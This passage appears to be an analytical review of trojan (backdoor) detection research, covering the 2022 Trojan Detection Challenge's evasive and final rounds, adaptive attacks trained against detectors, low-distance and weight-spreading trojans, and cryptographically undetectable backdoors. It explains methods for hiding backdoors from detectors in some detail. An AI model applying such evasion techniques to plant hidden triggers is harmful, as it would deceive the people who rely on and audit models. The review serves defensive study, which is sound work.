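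A team could have done this unintentionally by overcorrecting, so that its trojaned networks looked less suspicious than clean ones and could still be told apart from them. For example, an attacker who trains a network to ignore random triggers completely may make its predictions on images with those triggers steadier than a clean network's. The predictions are then spread more evenly over the digits, which raises their entropy, and the specificity detector ranks the network as less suspicious than the clean ones. Similarly, if the accuracy detector treats low accuracy as the warning sign, trojaned networks that classify ordinary digits slightly better than clean ones will push its score below 50%.

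The hypothetical defender in this track has labelled samples of the attack and can check whether a high score from each detector indicates a trojaned or a clean network. The corrected score is therefore the right one to use here.

MNTD's result still holds after the correction. Mazeika and colleagues name only the two fixed detectors as affected. MNTD should not be, because it learns from labelled examples which outputs go with trojans. If an attacker made those outputs differ in the opposite direction, training would adjust. An AUROC slightly below 50% for MNTD most likely reflects chance.

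The organisers also report that all the winning methods still beat the baseline trojans once they accounted for the flaw. This is a weaker claim than the published scores suggest. If they compared the highest AUROC after reversal, the winners' corrected scores could be anywhere from about 50% to just under 73.9%. A fixed detector that scored 30% on the winning trojans would fit everything the organisers published, and reversing its scores would raise that to 70%. The 49.3% figure therefore doesn't show that the winning trojans were undetectable, even by these three detectors.

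### How much of the ranking is chance

Only 4.9 points separate first place from third, and 200 networks on each side leave a good deal of room for chance. When a detector is truly at chance, every ordering of the networks is equally likely. If there are no ties, the variance of the AUROC for n trojaned and m clean networks is then

(n + m + 1) / (12·n·m).

With 200 of each, the variance is 401/480,000, so the standard error is 0.0289, or about 2.9 points. A detector with no ability would score between 44.3% and 55.7% in 95 of 100 such tests. All three winning scores are inside that range.

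Cross-validation hardly changes this figure. With 40 trojaned and 40 clean networks in a fold, the standard error of one fold is √(81/19,200), or 6.5 points, and averaging five independent folds gives 2.9 again. The folds are not quite independent, because any two share much of their training data, and MNTD's training is partly random, so the real uncertainty for MNTD is probably somewhat larger.

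The difference between two teams' scores includes the error in both. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 × √2, or about 4.1 points. It could be smaller, because the server compared every team's trojans with the same 200 clean networks, and an unusual sample of clean networks would raise or lower all the scores together. If this shared error cancels completely, the standard error falls to about 2.9 points. The 4.9-point gap between Di Tang and HRI is therefore between 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The gaps between neighbouring teams are smaller, at 3.3 and 1.6 points, so the scores do not establish which of the three teams made the most evasive trojans.

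The difference between the winners and the organisers' baseline is much clearer. HRI's score was 19.7 points lower than the evasive baseline's, or about five standard errors. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of that size, though the scoring flaw may account for part of it.

These calculations are less exact because the score is the highest of three AUROCs, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to exceed their true value. If three independent detectors all had a true AUROC of 50%, the highest measured AUROC would average about 52.4% and would be 54.2% or more in about a fifth of tests. HRI's result is therefore compatible with three detectors at chance.

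Di Tang's 49.3% is harder to get by chance, because all three detectors would have to score 49.3% or lower, which has a probability of about 7%. If the other two detectors are far below 50%, only MNTD matters and the probability rises to 40%. This is weak evidence that the winning entry benefited from the scoring flaw. Teams could make five submissions in the test phase. If the leaderboard kept the best, and all detectors were at chance, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts would score 49.3% or lower is about 29%. The three detectors may also not be independent, which would change these probabilities.

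### Small networks and three known detectors

The track used only small networks that recognise handwritten digits, partly as a precaution. Mazeika and colleagues saw that a contest for building evasive trojans could help attackers, so they restricted it to toy settings to prevent anyone from producing harmful trojans in state-of-the-art models. They also argued that if undetectable trojans are possible, defenders are better off knowing. The precaution is sensible, but it means the scores give little indication of what would happen with larger networks. A larger network has more parameters in which to hide a change, and it may also give a detector more places to look.

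The competition also drew very few participants, with at most 18 teams in the detection track, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which compares the major trojan contests. Entrants to the evasive track faced constraints that a real attacker wouldn't. They had to use the triggers they were given, although Pang and colleagues had found that optimising the trigger and the network together makes a trojan harder to detect. They also had to reach a 97% success rate, while some attackers would accept a lower rate for better concealment.

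Entrants knew in advance which three detectors they would face. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which the organisers used as baselines elsewhere in the contest, did not count toward the score, so teams had no direct incentive to evade trigger inversion. The score also treated the three detectors separately, while a real owner could combine them. Suppose three detectors each have an AUROC of 60%, make independent errors, and give scores that follow bell curves of equal width. Adding their scores gives an AUROC of about 67%. Detectors that each perform near chance against a trojan can therefore do noticeably better when combined.

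None of the three detectors analysed weights either, even though the contest's general rules allowed the detection track to use any feature derived from a network's trained parameters. The organisers had such a detector available. According to *论文阅读笔记*, the companion paper tested six detectors, including a simple classifier that used summary statistics of the parameters. The notes also say the paper's reviewers objected that this classifier detected evasive trojans more easily than standard ones and that the paper did not explain why. If the reviewers were right about this, making a network's outputs look clean may have left a clearer trace in its parameters.

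*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* later applied weight analysis to the organisers' networks from the detection track, not to the entrants' evasive ones. Entrants could not improve their scores by removing traces from the parameters, and within weeks new detectors, including one that read the parameters directly, caught trojans made with NJUST's method almost perfectly.

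## The Final Round of 2022: new detectors catch the evasive trojans

In the first week of November 2022, the organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge held a Final Round to test whether trojans that had fooled MNTD would also fool detectors that their makers had never seen. The trojans did not fool the new detectors, and the top three entries had AUROCs of 100%, 100% and 99.7%.

### Rules and data

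The organisers trained 1,000 networks on handwritten digits and planted trojans in half of them, using the method of NJUST, the team that came second in the evasive track. Half of the trojans had patch triggers and half had blended ones. According to *Final Round Dataset* (mmazeika, 2022), the post that released the networks, the triggers and target labels came from the same distribution as in the contest's Detection Track. The main change was how the organisers inserted the trojans.

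Entrants received no labelled examples of the new trojans. *Tracks* asked them to use their detectors from the primary round "without modification". They had trained these detectors on the Detection Track's training set, which included 250 labelled digit networks, half of them with trojans made by the organisers' own evasive method. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* also let teams combine the datasets of different tracks, which added another 250 trojaned digit networks, but no network in either set came from NJUST's method.

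The organisers originally planned to use the trojans of the evasive track's winner, Di Tang, but that team entered the Final Round with its own detector and shared first place. The switch to NJUST's trojans probably made little difference to the difficulty, since the gap between the two teams' evasion scores could have been due to chance.

### The scores in both detection rounds

| AUROC, % | Detection Track | Final Round |
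|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7 | 60.3 |
| MNTD | 63.4 | 49.8 |
| ABS | 62.9 | 49.0 |
| First place | 99.98 (Exness) | 100.00 (Di Tang) |
| Second place, or joint first | 99.96 (QCRI) | 100.00 (IUB) |
| Third place | 99.5 (HRI) | 99.7 (Exness) |

With 500 clean and 500 trojaned networks, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so MNTD and ABS were at chance in the Final Round. Neural Cleanse was more than five standard errors above chance, but still too weak to be of much use. Exness ranked the clean network above the trojaned one in about 750 of the 250,000 pairs. A single clean network ranked above all the trojaned ones would account for 500 of those errors.

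The Detection Track shows the same pattern on the organisers' own evasive trojans. Its four tasks used handwritten digits, two collections of small colour photographs, and German traffic signs, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those of the Final Round.

Teams in the Detection Track had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from, half of them trojaned, so the track tested detectors trained on samples of the attack they had to catch. MNTD could learn from the same samples as the winners but finished about 36 points behind them, so the gap reflects the kind of detector rather than access to examples.

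The baselines may have scored low partly because of how the organisers implemented them. In the discussion under *Primary Round Concluded* (mmazeika, 2022), Mazeika wrote that the organisers had made their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the contest's networks, but had not yet asked the original researchers to check either one. Implementation is less likely to explain MNTD's low score, because several of its creators co-wrote the contest paper.

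### Could feedback or the unlabelled networks have helped?

Each team could make five submissions during the three-day Final Round. In the primary round's test phase, the organisers hid the scores and counted each team's best submission, according to *Test phase has started* (mmazeika, 2022). It is unclear whether they also hid the scores in the Final Round.

Even if teams could see their scores, five submissions were too few to turn a useless detector into a perfect one. The best of five random submissions would average an AUROC of about 52%. A team also could not have worked out the labels from its scores. An AUROC on 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks has about 500,000 possible values, so four earlier scores could provide at most 76 bits of information, while identifying which 500 of the 1,000 networks are trojaned takes about 995 bits.

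However, a team could have used the visible scores to choose its detector. A team with five candidate detectors, only one of which worked on the new trojans, could have finished with 100%. That would be weaker evidence than a perfect score from a detector the team had picked in advance.

The unlabelled networks are a more serious concern. The contest's general rules, on the Trojan Detection Challenge website, let teams use statistics of the whole test set, and gave clustering and pseudo-labelling as examples. In pseudo-labelling, a team scores all the networks with a detector, then labels the highest-scoring ones as trojaned and the lowest-scoring ones as clean. Suppose 80 of the 100 highest-scoring networks are trojaned and 80 of the 100 lowest-scoring ones are clean. A new classifier trained on these 200 networks, with 80% of the labels correct, may learn features of the new trojans that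 the old detector missed. A method that used pseudo-labelling in the primary round could use it again "without modification".

Mazeika and colleagues do not report whether the winners did this. If they did, their detectors had partly adapted to NJUST's trojans without any labels. Someone screening a large model library could do the same, but a buyer with only one suspect model could not. Trojans would be much rarer in the library than in the contest, though, and would form a less obvious group.

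Exness, at least, had not practised on evasive trojans of its own. Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022) describes how three employees of the trading company worked on the contest from July to November but skipped the attack track. Their first successful idea, which came from brainstorming and reading, put them ahead on the leaderboard. When rivals caught up, the team developed a second approach and then, "at the very end", a third. The account doesn't make clear whether the third came before the Final Round networks were released. The organisers did check the winning teams' code by hand for breaches of the rules.

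### Detectors that read the parameters

Exness and IUB (a team from Indiana University) both built meta-classifiers that take a network's parameters as input, whereas MNTD takes the network's outputs on a few queries.

Detecting trojans directly from a network's parameters is difficult because there are so many of them. The Trojan Detection Challenge's file for the Final Round holds 1,000 networks in 851 megabytes, or roughly 200,000 parameters per network at four bytes each. A linear classifier with 200,000 inputs and 250 training examples can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit on the training set is therefore no evidence that the classifier has found a real sign of trojans.

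Exness computed a few simple summary statistics for each layer's parameters, combined them into one list and trained simple regressors on it. For example, five statistics for each of five layers would replace 200,000 numbers with 25. Statistics such as the average or the largest value also do not depend on the order of the neurons in a layer. This helps because that order is arbitrary, so the weight in a given position may have quite different functions in two networks.

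According to Mazeika and colleagues, this approach did well on the digit networks and both sets of photograph classifiers. They do not list the traffic-sign networks, which had a different design. Exness also used trigger inversion, and most winning teams used different methods for different tasks. The 99.98% score in the Detection Track therefore came from a collection of detectors, and summary statistics may account for only part of it.

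IUB's detector took the parameters themselves as input, arranged in one long sequence. It was a deep network of the kind used to classify time series, such as sound recordings or heart traces. Such a network can learn to recognise short patterns anywhere in the sequence, which may be why it worked despite the arbitrary order of the neurons. Mazeika and colleagues do not describe the detector behind Di Tang's perfect score.

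These detectors were less new than their scores suggest, since *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* and a simple classifier in the organisers' companion paper had already looked for trojans in the parameters. The contest compared its entrants only with Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS, none of which look for statistical marks in the parameters. The winners' lead might have been smaller if the baselines had included the organisers' own parameter classifier.

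### Why a trojan can have clean outputs and marked weights

Many different sets of weights give the same outputs. In many common designs, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. An attacker who makes a network's outputs look clean therefore constrains its weights only loosely. In Xu and colleagues' version of MNTD, ten queries to a digit classifier return 100 numbers, which a network with 200,000 parameters can match in a vast number of ways.

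The weights also have to store the trojan, so they must differ from those of the clean network that training started from. Even if each parameter changes only slightly, the overall change may be easy to detect, because a summary statistic combines thousands of these small changes.

Suppose a network has five layers of 20,000 weights, and that the weights of clean networks behave like independent draws from a bell curve. The standard deviation of a layer's weights differs between clean networks by about 1/√40,000, or 0.5%. Suppose also that planting a trojan moves every weight by a random amount, typically 14% of the size of an ordinary weight. This raises each layer's standard deviation by about 1%, since √(1 + 0.14²) ≈ 1.01.

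No single weight would look unusual, but the rise is twice the normal variation between networks. This statistic would give an AUROC of about 92% from one layer and 99.9% from all five together. Real clean networks vary more, so the example overstates the detector's accuracy. But it shows that moving the weights in random directions would not be enough to hide a trojan, because this still increases their spread.

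There is some direct evidence that the marks lay in the overall distribution of the weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tested a linear classifier on the Detection Track's digit networks. The classifier scored 54% on the raw weights and 87% on weights sorted by value within each layer. Sorting discards each weight's position in the layer and keeps only its value.

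The organisers may have left one such mark in place, the coordinated shift in the parameters described in *论文阅读笔记*. They designed randomisation to remove this shift, but they don't mention randomisation when describing the Detection Track's trojans, only specificity and similarity to clean networks. If they left randomisation out, as they did for the evasive track's baseline, then Exness's statistics were well suited to finding a flaw the organisers already knew about. This would not explain the Final Round, where the trojans came from NJUST's method.

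### Traces of how the networks were made

The winning detectors may also have recognised signs of extra training rather than trojans. The organisers put their evasive networks through a second stage of training that ordinary clean networks did not have. Any additional training changes the weights, whether or not it plants a trojan, so a detector that learned to recognise this second stage would score very well in the contest even if it could not tell a trojan from harmless fine-tuning.

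The contest had a similar problem at the start, in July 2022, when a participant found a loophole in the Detection Track's validation networks and the organisers replaced the whole set. *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (mmazeika, 2022) banned features that were "clearly loopholes", such as a counter, stored with some networks, of the training batches processed. Extra training would raise that counter and expose every fine-tuned network. But the new rule still allowed every feature derived from the trained parameters, so teams could use the traces that this training leaves in the weights.

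MNTD scored nine points lower on the replacement set. Mazeika suspected random variation in the triggers and target labels, which is possible but not very convincing. If the organisers drew the triggers and labels independently for each network, the standard error of an AUROC on 1,000 networks is at most 2.2 points, and the standard error of the difference between two sets is at most 3.2. Nine points is nearly three times that. Random variation in MNTD's training could have added to the difference, or the two sets may have differed in some unidentified way.

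This explanation could still be right even though the Detection Track's detectors worked on NJUST's trojans. If NJUST also started from fully trained clean networks, both kinds of trojaned network would carry traces of a second stage of training, and a detector that picked up those traces would work on both.

The organisers could separate the two explanations with a simple control: put clean networks through NJUST's whole procedure without the trigger, then run the winning detectors on them. High scores for these networks would mean the detectors were responding to the procedure. Mazeika and colleagues report no such test.

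The answer matters outside the contest because people often fine-tune clean models. If a detector recognised only fine-tuning, and half of the clean models in a library had been fine-tuned, it would rank trojaned models above the untouched clean ones but could not distinguish trojaned models from fine-tuned clean ones. Its AUROC would fall from 100% to 75%, and any threshold that caught the trojans would also flag half of the clean models.

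### Two readings of the reversal

Mazeika and colleagues take the results as good news for defenders. They conclude that a trojan's ability to evade existing detectors is "not a strong assurance" that it will evade others. Their argument assumes that NJUST's trojans evaded MNTD, and the evidence for this is strong. MNTD scored at most 52.6% on them in the evasive track, where it had labelled samples, and 49.8% in the Final Round, where it had none. The argument also assumes that the successful teams built their detectors without knowing these trojans, which is largely true, apart from anything they learned from the unlabelled networks.

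If the winning detectors were responding to trojans and not merely to fine-tuning, this result shows that a trojan hidden from a detector that examines outputs can still be found by one that examines weights. A general advantage for defenders requires two further conditions. First, the attacker has to commit to a trojan before the defender chooses a detector. This is realistic for a public library, where old files can be scanned again with newer detectors, although a trojan may have done its damage by then. Second, practical trojans have to leave traces that some detector can find, even when the attacker tries to remove them. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that avoiding a large effect on the parameters "may be challenging", but their evidence comes from two ways of planting trojans in fairly small image classifiers, and the contest did not reward NJUST for hiding traces in the weights.

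A more pessimistic reading is that 100% is once again a score against a fixed attack, much like the high scores that MNTD and Neural Cleanse had on ordinary trojans in 2019. NJUST had no reason to work on a weakness that could not hurt its result.

The pessimistic reading also requires that an attacker can train against the new detectors, which seems likely. Averages, standard deviations and the output of a deep classifier all change smoothly with the weights, so an attacker could add either detector's score to the training objective, as Xu and colleagues did with MNTD. It is uncertain whether the attacker could then remove the marks without weakening the trojan or exposing it to detectors that analyze outputs. The earlier defeats of MNTD and Neural Cleanse make this plausible, but they do not establish it for detectors that analyze weights.

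The two readings agree about everything the contest measured. They differ over a combination that it left out.

| Detector and round | Labelled samples of the trojans? | Did the attacker prepare for this kind of detector? | AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD, evasive track | Yes | Yes | At most 52.6 |
| MNTD, Final Round | No | Yes | 49.8 |
| Exness, Final Round | No | No | 99.7 |
| IUB, Final Round | No | No | 100.00 |
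| Detector that reads weights | Yes or no | Yes | Not tested |

The Final Round gives a good estimate of how well these detectors find NJUST's trojans in small digit networks. It provides only an upper bound of about 100% on the fixed-detector floor, the lowest score an attacker could force on them, which rules out almost nothing. An attacker who knew about Exness's statistics might have lowered the score to 50% or not moved it at all. The contest closed on 5 November, and NJUST had no opportunity to revise its trojans.

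## Attackers who answer the detector, and the theoretical limits of detection, 2022 to 2026

In the 2022 contest, an attacker could respond to a retrained detector only by submitting a new set of trojans and waiting for the score. In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu's team automated this exchange. The attacker trains the trojaned networks against a copy of MNTD, updates the copy, and repeats both steps for 20 rounds before releasing the networks. The 20 rounds took 67 hours for digit networks.

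### Twenty rounds against MNTD

In each round, the detector first learns to separate the outputs of clean and trojaned networks on random inputs. The attacker then adjusts the trojaned networks so that the updated detector classifies their outputs as clean, while keeping the networks accurate on ordinary inputs and responsive to the trigger.

Sahabandu's team proves that the attacker wins this game at its solution. The argument resembles the one behind generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to make images that another can't tell from real ones. If clean networks produce an output z with probability q_C(z) and trojaned networks produce it with probability q_T(z), the best detector estimates the chance that z came from a clean network as

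q_C(z) / (q_C(z) + q_T(z)).

Against this detector, the attacker does best by making q_T equal to q_C. The detector's estimate is then one half for every output, so its AUROC is 50%. The proof assumes that a trojaned network can match clean networks' outputs on random inputs and still respond to its trigger, which is plausible because random inputs almost never contain the trigger. The result describes the solution of the game, which 20 rounds of training may not reach.

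The team measured MNTD's AUROC on the adapted trojans with the original detector, the previous round's detector (so the attacker moves last), and the latest round's detector (so the defender moves last).

| AUROC of MNTD, % | Ordinary trojans | Adapted, original detector | Adapted, attacker moves last | Adapted, defender moves last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
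| Digits, blended | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 96.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 98.6 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100, blended | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| Speech, short insert | 99.4 | 19.0 | 3.6 | 27.7 |
| Speech, blended | 99.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 75.3 |

Where the result is zero, the trojaned networks can still be told apart from clean ones, because reversing the scores would give 100%. These trojans get past a detector that flags only high scores, but an owner who also flagged suspiciously low scores would catch both the ordinary trojans and the adapted ones. An attacker who expected this would aim for the middle of the clean range, whereas the team's training objective pushes the scores as low as possible.

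The last column is more informative because it bears on the retrained floor. MNTD scored between 62% and 88% in seven of the eight cases, compared with at most 54.2% against the winners of the 2022 contest. The theory predicts 50%, so the training evidently stopped well short of the solution.

The 27.7% for speech is strange, since a detector that has just learned from labelled samples should not rank them backwards. This is possibly because the published algorithm gives the detector only one small update per round. A real defender could train a new detector to completion, so the whole column may understate what retraining can achieve.

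Evasion also reduced performance on the harder tasks. Accuracy on ordinary speech commands fell from 83% to about 75%, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by four to five points. For blended triggers on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate dropped from 96% to 89%.

### Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR

The team also ran the detectors Neural Cleanse, STRIP, and TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse designed to raise fewer false alarms. STRIP normally screens individual inputs, but here the team used it to score whole models. The figures below are averages over the same eight cases.

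| Mean AUROC, % | Ordinary trojans | Adapted all-to-all trojans |
|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 98.2 | 1.0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 71.4 | 55.2 |
| STRIP | 76.8 | 42.3 |
| TABOR | 74.9 | 58.8 |

For the scores in the second column, the attacker trained only against MNTD, not against each detector. To evade the other three, the team switched to all-to-all trojans. Neural Cleanse was already close to chance on these in Xu and colleagues' 2019 tests, without any adaptation by the attacker. The team gives no scores for all-to-all trojans without the 20 rounds of training, so it is unclear whether that training contributed to the drop. The team's conclusion that the attack's success is "largely agnostic to the detection mechanism" therefore goes too far.

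All four detectors work from a network's outputs, and the team deliberately limited the study to this type. The study includes no weight analysis, which did so well in the 2022 Final Round. The attacker's objective doesn't limit changes to the parameters, so weight analysis might find the adapted trojans quite easily.

### Backdoor distance

An attacker who trains against MNTD learns to evade that particular detector. In *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for a property that would make trojans hard for detectors in general to find. The paper describes the attack that Di Tang, the first author, used to win the evasive track of the 2022 contest. When the paper was written, the attack had lowered the score of the contest's retrained MNTD to 44.4%.

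Tang and colleagues represent a task as a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y. In the clean task P, inputs appear with their natural frequencies and labels. The trojaned task T is the same except for triggered inputs, which appear as often as the attacker chooses and usually carry the target label. The backdoor distance is

d(P, T) = max over h of (E_T[h(x, y)] − E_P[h(x, y)]),

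where h can be any function that gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and E is the average under each task. The distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Someone who sees one labelled example, equally likely to come from either task, can guess its source correctly with a probability of at most (1 + d)/2.

Suppose a trigger works on one class that makes up 10% of all images, and the attacker adds one triggered image for every ten images in that class. About 1% of the images in the trojaned task then contain the trigger. If such images never occur in clean data, the distance is about 0.01.

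An attacker can reduce this distance by choosing a trigger that leaves images looking natural, so that similar images also occur in clean data, and by making the network give the target label only a slightly higher probability than any other label. Suppose triggered images make up 1% of the clean task, and a clean network gives them the target label with a probability of 45%, while the trojaned network gives it 55%. The distance is then 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. The trojan still works, because 55% is enough to make the target label the network's output.

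To compare attacks, Tang and colleagues divide the distance by the share of inputs the trigger applies to and by the rate at which the attacker adds triggered copies. The two examples have normalised distances of about 1 and 0.1. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary patch trojan had a normalised distance of 0.98. WB, an earlier attack that makes hidden-layer activity similar for triggered and clean images, had a distance of 0.67. The new attack had a distance of 0.37 and a success rate of 99.9%.

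In theory, low-distance trojans should evade detectors that examine outputs. If the attacker chooses the most favourable rate of triggered copies, the normalised distance is an upper bound on the average extra probability that a trojaned network, compared with a clean one, gives the target label on triggered inputs. A small distance therefore leaves less to find for a detector that searches for inputs where the two kinds of network disagree. A similar bound applies to differences in hidden-layer activity.

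For weights, Tang and colleagues instead prove a lower bound. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they show that planting the trojan must change the weights by at least an amount proportional to the distance. A small distance therefore allows a small change in the weights but does not guarantee one, so this result does not assure an attacker that the trojan will evade weight analysis.

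### The test against six detectors

For each of four image datasets, Tang and colleagues trained 200 clean networks and 200 trojaned networks per attack. With six attacks, this made 800 clean and 4,800 trojaned networks in total. They report accuracy instead of AUROC, but chance is again 50% because the two groups in each comparison are equal in size.

| Mean accuracy over four datasets, % | Patch | WB | Low-distance |
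|---|---|---|---|
| K-ARM | 98 | 78 | 61 |
| MNTD | 99 | 85 | 53 |
| ABS | 98 | 58 | 51 |
| TND | 98 | 64 | 51 |
| SCAn | 98 | 67 | 61 |
| Activation clustering | 95 | 58 | 54 |

K-ARM is a more efficient method related to Neural Cleanse. TND compares two kinds of adversarial perturbation, which tend to resemble each other in trojaned networks. SCAn and activation clustering check whether the hidden-layer activity of one class splits into two separate groups. Both require inputs that include some triggered ones, which a buyer with only the model does not have.

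All six detectors did much worse on the low-distance trojans, and all but K-ARM and SCAn were close to chance. With 400 networks per test, the standard error at chance is 2.5 points, so an accuracy of 61% is clearly better than guessing, though of little practical use.

Tang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 between normalised distance and "detectability", the best detector's accuracy rescaled to run from 0 at chance to 1. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and dataset have both values above 0.9, so the data form three clusters that a line fits easily. In a more convincing second experiment, they used only their own attack on CIFAR-10, varied the target distance over nine settings, and again found a correlation of 0.98, this time with K-ARM and SCAn as the only detectors.

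Detectability, defined in this way, depends on which detectors are available, so a new one could raise it. Weight analysis would be the obvious candidate, but the study did not include it. Although Tang and colleagues classify ABS and TND as "detection on model weights", both work by running the network, and neither computes statistics of its parameters. The 2022 Final Round did have weight-reading detectors, but the organisers tested them on NJUST's trojans instead of this attack.

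The narrow margin that keeps the distance low is also a weakness, because a user could block many triggered inputs without any detection by rejecting low-confidence predictions. On handwritten digits, rejecting predictions below 80% confidence lowered a clean network's accuracy from 99.35% to 98.61%. Tang and colleagues expect a larger loss on harder tasks.

### Attacks that spread a trojan through the weights

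In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 earlier attacks and found that each failed against at least one defence that works on a network's parameters. These defences delete suspicious neurons or train the network further on clean data to remove a possible trojan, rather than scoring the model. They often succeed because the earlier trojans depended on a few neurons that reacted strongly to the trigger.

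Xu, Liu and colleagues then built an attack, Grond, that weakens such neurons during training, so that the trojan spreads across the network. On CIFAR-10, Grond's attack success rate averaged 91.7% across four defences that delete neurons, compared with 33.9% for an ordinary patch trojan. Across five defences based on further training, Grond averaged 93.4% and the patch trojan 29.8%.

They also ran five detectors on 60 networks trojaned with Grond. Neural Cleanse flagged 8, TABOR flagged 7, and the newer BTI-DBF flagged 11. FeatureRE and Unicorn flagged none. These counts cover only trojaned networks, so they don't give an AUROC. All five detectors use trigger inversion, so weight analysis remains untested against Grond.

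Resistance to removal is poor evidence of resistance to weight analysis. Deleting neurons fails when no small group of them carries the trojan, but layer-wide statistics like Exness's might still reveal it. Weakening the prominent neurons might also create a new pattern that such a detector could learn. On the other hand, Grond might evade weight analysis, because it keeps individual weights from becoming unusually large and extreme values are among the features that weight analysis uses. A fairly simple experiment to decide this would be to train a classifier on the parameters of clean and Grond networks and test it on new ones.

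### Trojans that no efficient detector can find

Experiments with particular attacks and detectors can't show whether a better detector exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used cryptography to answer this for certain constructions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They call a trojan undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than chance at telling the attacker's networks from honestly trained ones. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. This limit holds even if the detector's owner knows the attack and generates any practical number of examples, so the retrained floor is 50% for every efficient detector.

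Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the detector can see.

The black-box result applies to any classifier but assumes the detector can only submit inputs and read the answers. The backdoor relies on a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the classifier's answer with the one the attacker wants.

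In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, who can get any application approved by changing a few of its least significant digits so that they encode a valid signature. Even if the bank tested the classifier on as many applications as it could process, it would have almost no chance of finding a valid signature. Even someone who has seen many of these altered applications can't produce a new one.

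This construction defeats MNTD and every other detector that relies on queries. It offers no protection against a detector that reads the parameters, because the signature checker is part of the network and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it.

In the white-box result, the detector sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The price is that the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. The main example computes

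sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ),

where an honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the phases bᵢ at random and then learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the same procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of essentially every cosine, which reverses the sum and therefore the answer. A client who checked that the supplier had run the right training program on the right data would still miss the trojan, unless the client also checked the source of the random numbers.

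A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. With both constructions, anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to obtain the key and reuse it.

These random-feature networks are far from the ones used in practice. Tang and colleagues note that a random-feature network can't learn even a single ReLU unit unless it is exponentially large in the dimension of the input. Deep networks also continue to change during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues, who call their result a proof of concept, leave open whether their white-box trojans would survive those changes.

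### The assumptions in 2026

All these theorems depend on unproved assumptions. The black-box result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The random-feature construction assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. The ReLU construction assumes that Sparse PCA is hard, which is the problem of deciding whether a set of random vectors varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. A proof of any of these assumptions would also prove that P ≠ NP.

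Researchers were still relying on the same kinds of assumptions in 2026. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) uses Sparse PCA, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) uses a lattice-based problem. Neither paper reports a break in either problem. This is only modest reassurance, because it shows what these researchers knew, not whether the problems are hard.

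The theorems depend on different assumptions. An efficient algorithm for the lattice problems would invalidate the assumption behind the proof for random Fourier features and break some signature schemes. The black-box result would still hold as long as any one-way function exists, because the attacker could switch to another signature scheme.

### Undetectable compared with what?

Choudhary and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) had already extended it to deep networks, but relied on a cryptographic method for scrambling programs, which Choudhary and colleagues consider impractical.

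Their own attack adds a faint signal to a small share of the weights in the classifier's last layers and covers it with random noise. Detecting the signal is then at least as hard as Sparse PCA. The formal problem is to distinguish random vectors with covariance I, which vary equally in all directions, from vectors with covariance

I + θ·v·vᵀ,

where v is the hidden direction and θ is the extra variance along it. The difficulty is computational. An algorithm with unlimited time could try every possible small set of coordinates.

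The comparison model in this proof is the original classifier with the same kind of noise added but no trojan. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must not flag it, because under their assumptions it gives the same answers as the original. But people who publish clean models don't normally add this noise. If only attackers do, a detector that recognises the noise could separate trojaned models from clean ones perfectly without contradicting the theorem. The winning detectors of 2022 may have similarly benefited from traces of extra training. The theorem would matter more if honest publishers also added noise, because any efficient detector that caught the trojans would also flag their clean models.

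The trojaned classifiers were 1.5 to 8.5 points less accurate than the clean baseline, which is also hard to reconcile with the guarantee. If the noise caused the loss, the noisy comparison model does not give the same answers as the original. If the hidden signal caused it, a simple accuracy test helps distinguish the trojaned model from the comparison model. The hardness assumption is about what happens as networks grow, so a measurable gap in a network of ordinary size does not refute the proof, but it does mean that the proof can't establish how detectable these particular networks are.

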